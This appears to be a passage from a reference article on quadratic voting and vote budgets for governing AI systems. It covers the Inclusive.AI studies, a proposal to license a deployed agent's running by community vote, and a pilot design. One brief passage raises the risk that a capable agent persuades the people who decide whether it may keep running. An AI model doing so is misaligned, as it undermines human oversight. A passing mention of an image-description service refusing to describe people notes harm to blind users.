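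In simulations of 25 donors in five groups, the new formula produced at least as much total welfare as the old one, even when group membership poorly predicted who cared about whom. Unlike the real rounds, the simulations had only one project and an unlimited fund. Gitcoin's organisers liked the formula, but the evidence from Gitcoin doesn't show that the money went to better projects.

One of the eight managers pointed out that the formula can't distinguish agreement from coordination. Donors who had watched the projects for several rounds and independently reached the same conclusions looked connected, so their support counted for less.

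The cooperative's forty would have the same problem. They vote alike because they share a concern, but a discount for similar ballots could treat them as one person with forty accounts. With the bonus vote, they would lose the records decision if their 80 votes were discounted by more than a quarter. With credits, they would lose it if the discount were more than half. The sixty also vote alike, but the discount would reduce their votes by less if their past votes had been more varied.

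To reduce this risk, a designer could use similarity only to choose which accounts to check, and count every vote in full once its owner has proved to be a separate person. In yes-or-no votes, formulas that discount support make every change harder to pass if they apply only to votes in favour.

### When people disagree about facts

Quadratic pricing can also fail when everyone is honest. Benhaim and co-authors found that convex prices, under which each extra vote costs more than the last, can silence better-informed voters when people disagree about facts rather than values.

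Suppose the cooperative votes on whether a software update is safe. One resident is an engineer who is right about such questions 90 percent of the time. Ten neighbours are each right 55 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all ten disagree with her, she still has about a 55 percent chance of being right, because her opinion is slightly stronger evidence than all of theirs combined. She spends all 14 of her credits, and each neighbour spends one. She would win 14 to 10 if each credit counted as one vote, but under quadratic voting her 14 credits give her only 3.74 votes, and she loses.

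A uniform price would help her only because she judges her own knowledge accurately. An overconfident neighbour could spend 14 credits just as easily, and neither scheme distinguishes between them. If residents mostly disagree about what will happen rather than what they want, the question should go to an inspector, as the safety of the boiler would.

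## What has been tried with AI, and how to run a pilot

Language models can also vote with credits, on questions much like the one about the software update. For example, several models could each draft an answer to a user's question, then spread credits over the drafts to choose which one the user sees. This vote combines judgements about which answer is best, and the result doesn't affect the models. Success here would therefore be little evidence of how well credits work in a vote on whether an AI may keep permanent records, which combines people's interests.

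Equal budgets are also harder to justify for models. A model that is usually right should count for more than one that is often wrong, but with equal budgets several less accurate models could outvote it, as the engineer's neighbours outvoted her. Weights based on each model's track record would work better.

### What people voted on in Inclusive.AI

The closest thing to a test with people is a website where users talk to an AI agent about how a model should behave, discuss it with each other and then vote with tokens. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues tried it with 183 people in *Inclusive.AI*. They recruited people with visual impairments and people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, because developers often make decisions that harm such groups without consulting them. One of their examples is Be My AI, a service that describes pictures for blind people, which caused an outcry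 by refusing to describe pictures with people in them.

Participants looked at an image that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had produced from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". After discussing stereotypes in such images, they voted on four options: leave the model as it was, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to requests.

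In a later study, *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues paid 30 dollars each to 114 participants from the United States, who read GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Their options were to keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a feedback loop with users, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

Both studies randomly assigned people to one of four arms, two using quadratic voting and two using a comparison method. For each method, one arm gave everyone the same number of tokens, and the other gave 80 percent of the tokens to 20 percent of the participants to imitate the influence of early adopters.

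The earlier paper calls the comparison method ranked voting, and the later one calls it weighted voting, in which people divide their tokens among the options. Both studies almost certainly used weighted voting, because the earlier paper reports what share of their tokens people in the "ranked" arms gave to each option, and a ballot that only ranks options has no such shares. The researchers seem to have used the labels loosely, since the later paper's tables still use "ranked" and the survey that Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) included with a preprint of it uses "weighted ranking". In effect, both studies compared a quadratic price with a uniform one.

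The rule for converting tokens into votes matters a good deal when tokens are unequal. If early adopters are 20 percent of voters and hold 80 percent of the tokens, each has 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. Under weighted voting, the early adopters control 80 percent of the votes. Under quadratic voting, 16 times the tokens give only 4 times the votes, so the early adopters control 50 percent if everyone divides their tokens in the same way.

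### What the votes changed

Sharma and colleagues conclude in both papers that the voting rules affected the outcomes. The average share of tokens that people gave each option only weakly supports this. The table shows two of the four options from each study.

| Arm | DALL·E: track preferences | DALL·E: use additional information | Debate: more specific facts | Debate: analyse emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
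| Quadratic, equal tokens | 32% | 16% | 43% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 34% | 15% | 33% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 32% | 25% | 39% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 30% | 28% | 40% | 24% |

In the DALL·E study, tracking preferences had the highest average in every arm, though these averages cover only 102 of the 183 participants. People using quadratic voting gave about 11 percentage points less to the option of using additional information. The difference was statistically significant in a simple test, but not in one that allowed the effect of the voting method to depend on how the tokens were distributed.

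In the debate study, the four options ranked in the same order by average in every arm: facts, emotions, feedback loop, current model. These averages count every participant equally and leave out the square root, so the official winner could still have differed in some arms. But they give little sign that the voting method changed what people wanted.

The effects on how people felt about the vote were somewhat clearer. In the DALL·E study, participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than weighted voting by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties by about 0.2 points each. The study examined more than twenty such ratings, so chance alone would make about one of them look significant. The clearest result was that people with equal tokens rated the distribution of voting power as much less likely to lead to unexpected outcomes, by almost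 a full point.

In the debate study, people were also less worried about unexpected outcomes when they had quadratic voting or equal tokens. But average satisfaction was lowest with quadratic voting and equal tokens, at 3.89 out of 5, and highest with quadratic voting and unequal tokens, at 4.17. Equal tokens raised ratings of political equality by 0.8 points, but the preprint's survey measured this partly with a question about whether wealthy people have more political influence than ordinary citizens. It is unclear whether participants took that as a question about the vote or about their country.

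Neither paper reports that any vote changed a deployed model, although OpenAI funded the later study. Participants in the DALL·E study were still confident that the researchers would use their contributions appropriately, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average. Some of the good ratings may therefore reflect an expectation that nobody has fulfilled. Other participants doubted that developers would act on the results.

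The studies also can't show whether a vote budget protects minorities. Each arm voted once, on four rival options, so nobody had to give up influence over one decision to gain it on another. The researchers had no separate measure of intensity, so they couldn't check whether the right side won. In the later paper, they write that quadratic voting gave marginalised voices significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have, but neither study had an arm that used one person, one vote.

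### An agent that runs only with enough support

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a vote that would directly control a deployed agent. At regular intervals, the people it affects decide whether it may run and how much computing power it gets. They contribute a special currency either to authorise the agent or to halt it. The mechanism then works as follows:

1. It calculates the support and the opposition from the contributions on each side, using the same formula as quadratic funding.
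2. It authorises the agent if three conditions hold. An outside body has certified the agent as safe, support reaches a minimum level, and support exceeds opposition by a set margin. An agent that is already running can have a smaller margin than one that is starting up.
3. It issues a licence for a limited amount of computing power. More net support buys more, up to a ceiling that no amount of support can raise. The chips enforce the licence, so the agent stops when it runs out or expires.
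4. If the agent runs, the mechanism spends all the contributions. If not, it refunds them and adds a bonus for people who contributed early.

The company running the agent also posts a bond. If an independent process finds that an authorised agent did harm, the company loses the bond, and the people who opposed the agent and were harmed by it receive the money.

The main theorem assumes that everyone knows what the agent is worth to everyone else and that people are willing to contribute up to roughly what the result is worth to them. In equilibria where no group could do better by changing its contributions together, the agent runs exactly when the support and opposition calculated from people's true values meet the conditions. One step in the proof looks doubtful. It treats objectors who are bound to lose as no worse off for having contributed, but the mechanism spends their contributions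 if the agent runs, so someone who expects to lose would rather contribute nothing.

Even if the theorem holds, the result can lower total welfare. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters value the agent at 4 each, or 20 in total, and one objector would lose 36. The supporters' count is (5 × √4)² = 100 against an opposition of 36, so the agent runs if the required margin is no more than 64 and the minimum support no more than 100.

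This differs from quadratic voting with money, where someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. Here that person contributes three times as much but gets only √3, or about 1.7, times the weight. If the cooperative used the mechanism for an agent whose only job was to keep permanent records, the forty objectors, who value the decision at 3, would stop it by 4,800 to 3,600. Thirty objectors would lose by 2,700 to 4,900, despite having 90 points at stake against 70. It would take 37 objectors to win, and their margin would be very small.

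Chandra and colleagues consider this preference for broad support a strength because it keeps wealthy people from dominating. That is a good reason when contributions depend on wealth, but if everyone starts with the same amount to contribute, the rule mostly weakens small groups that care strongly.

The mechanism exists only as a proposal, and Chandra and colleagues limit it to agents with a clearly defined community and reversible effects, such as one that allocates a town's electricity. They exclude general consumer chatbots. They do not solve the problem that a capable agent might persuade the people who decide whether it may run. Inclusive.AI would give an AI an opportunity to persuade voters, since users talk to an AI agent about model behavior before they vote.

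### Equal currency for every user's agent

People could also let their own AI agents do the spending. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving each user the same initial amount of a virtual currency, which the user's agent could use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data or a place at the front of a queue. In one of their scenarios, two agents want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in exchange for currency from the other, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

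The proposal builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that a fair auction should pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody should prefer anyone else's share, including any leftover currency, to their own. The test makes sense for goods that people can hold in different amounts, but it doesn't help with the records proposal, because a rule for the whole building gives everyone the same result and the forty have no separate shares to compare.

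Giving everyone the same amount of currency also doesn't guarantee equal influence. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly and use what it wins more efficiently. People who have no agent, or don't want one bidding for them, would need another form of representation. The same problems would arise if agents cast people's votes. Tomašev and colleagues also consider letting people exchange the virtual currency for ordinary money under supervision. This would be a mistake for a voting budget, because wealthy users could buy their neighbours' credits.

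### A pilot with 120 groups

Nobody seems to have tested whether vote budgets help minorities over a long run of binding decisions about an AI. The following pilot is this reference's own proposal. Its numbers are judgements, and an organiser should check them in a small trial first.

The pilot needs many separate groups, because each group's whole series of votes counts as a single observation. It would have 120 groups of about 25 people who already share an AI assistant, for example in housing cooperatives, student societies or small workplaces. Each group would have its own copy of the assistant, so its votes could change the settings without affecting anyone else. Each group would make 30 yes-or-no decisions over ten months, three a month.

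1. **Survey the groups.** Ask members which side they take on 30 possible settings and how much each one matters to them.
2. **Match them in threes.** Put similar groups together and give all three the same decisions in the same order. In 30 of these trios, the smaller side should have the larger stake in at least three decisions. In the other 10, it should never have the larger stake, so that the pilot shows how much harm a budget does where it has nothing to add.
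3. **Assign the voting rules at random.** Within each trio, one group uses majority voting, one a bonus vote and one quadratic credits.
4. **Publish ballots early.** Members should see each ballot two weeks ahead, together with the one for the following month, so that they can decide whether to save.
5. **Make the results binding.** The winning setting takes effect within a week, and an independent person can suspend it if it causes harm.

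The organiser would check voters against membership lists and keep safety questions and basic rights off the ballot. The assistant shouldn't discuss the proposals with members. Members should be free to campaign and form blocs, because otherwise the pilot couldn't show how often a majority blocks a minority.

| Arm | Budget for each ballot | What members can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | One vote on each decision | Nothing |
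| Bonus vote | One regular vote on each decision and one bonus vote of the same weight | One unused bonus vote |
| Quadratic credits | 100 credits, with votes in steps of 0.1 | Up to 100 unused credits |

The carry-over lets people save for something important without building up a large stock. The small steps prevent the errors that whole votes caused in the cooperative. If the votes are tied, the side with more people wins.

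Ballot wording also needs a trial. In the debate study, the researchers first offered options such as "Context-Aware Adaptation". After a trial run, they replaced them with plainer ones such as "Provide more specific facts".

### Measuring intensity without the ballots

If the organiser used the votes to measure how much people care, the budget schemes would look good almost automatically. A separate research team should therefore survey members shortly before each ballot and promise that the answers will never affect a result. Each member says which side they support on each of the three decisions, then divides 100 points among four outcomes: winning each decision and receiving a 10-euro voucher.

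Because the voucher is the same every month, it shows when a whole ballot matters little to someone. Members must give it at least one point. The team divides each member's points for a decision by their points for that month's voucher. It then scales each member's 30 results to the same total, so that people who care little about 10 euros don't count for more. If a setting can differ from person to person, the team could draw one member at random and give them either the voucher or their preferred setting, whichever they scored higher. This rewards members for ranking the two correctly, but not for giving exact scores.

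The pilot should use the first survey only to match the groups. Some groups will look suitable because of chance errors in their answers, and using the same answers to measure welfare would make the budgets look better than they are.

Since the monthly surveys record which side everyone takes, the team can work out what majority voting would have decided in each group that uses a budget. If the gain in the share of surplus over majority voting has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across groups, thirty groups give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gain of about 4 points. Both schemes gained more than that in the combined Californian simulations.

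A pilot still needs groups that actually use majority voting, because people may campaign differently or turn out in different numbers under another rule. But if the standard deviation between groups is 10 points, comparing groups that use different rules could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

Surveys and ballots would take each member about four hours over the ten months. The organiser should pay members to complete the surveys but not to vote, since paying them to vote would raise turnout above its level in ordinary use.

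### Which results would count as failure

The organiser should publish the failure thresholds before the first ballot. The table applies to each budget scheme separately and uses the 30 trios where a minority sometimes ought to win.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minority victories | Decisions that the side with fewer people wins | Less than one per group on average, or more than a third of them lower total welfare |
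| Total welfare | Share of surplus over all 30 decisions, compared with majority voting | An average gain of less than 5 points |
| Inequality | Average welfare of the worst-off fifth of each group | No improvement on majority voting |
| Unspent budget | Share of bonus votes or credits that expire unused | More than 25 percent |
| Comprehension | A quiz of five questions about the rules, before the sixth ballot | Fewer than 80 percent of members answer four correctly |

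An average just below a threshold could be due to chance, so a scheme should fail on welfare only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the gain lies below 5 points. With the assumed variation, that means an average gain of about 2 points or less. If the interval includes 5 points, the result is inconclusive and the organiser would need more groups.

If a scheme improves neither total welfare nor the position of the worst-off fifth in the pilot, the organiser should drop it. If it helps the worst-off but lowers total welfare, the groups have to decide whether the extra equality is worth the loss. If members fail the quiz or let much of their budget expire, the organiser should simplify the ballot or shorten the saving period, then test the scheme again.

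A quiz can't show whether people use their votes sensibly, so the team should also check how many members put the bonus vote on the decision they gave the most points. More than 80 percent of the Columbia students said they would. A lower figure might mean that members are confused, or that a majority is trying to block a minority. Comparing the first five ballots with the last five would help tell these apart. Confusion should fade with practice, while blocking would probably become more common and minority victories rarer.

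Each arm has only ten trios where the smaller side never has the larger stake, so they can give only a rough estimate of the harm. But if a scheme loses more than 5 points on average in these trios, an organiser should check that other groups' priorities differ before offering it to them.
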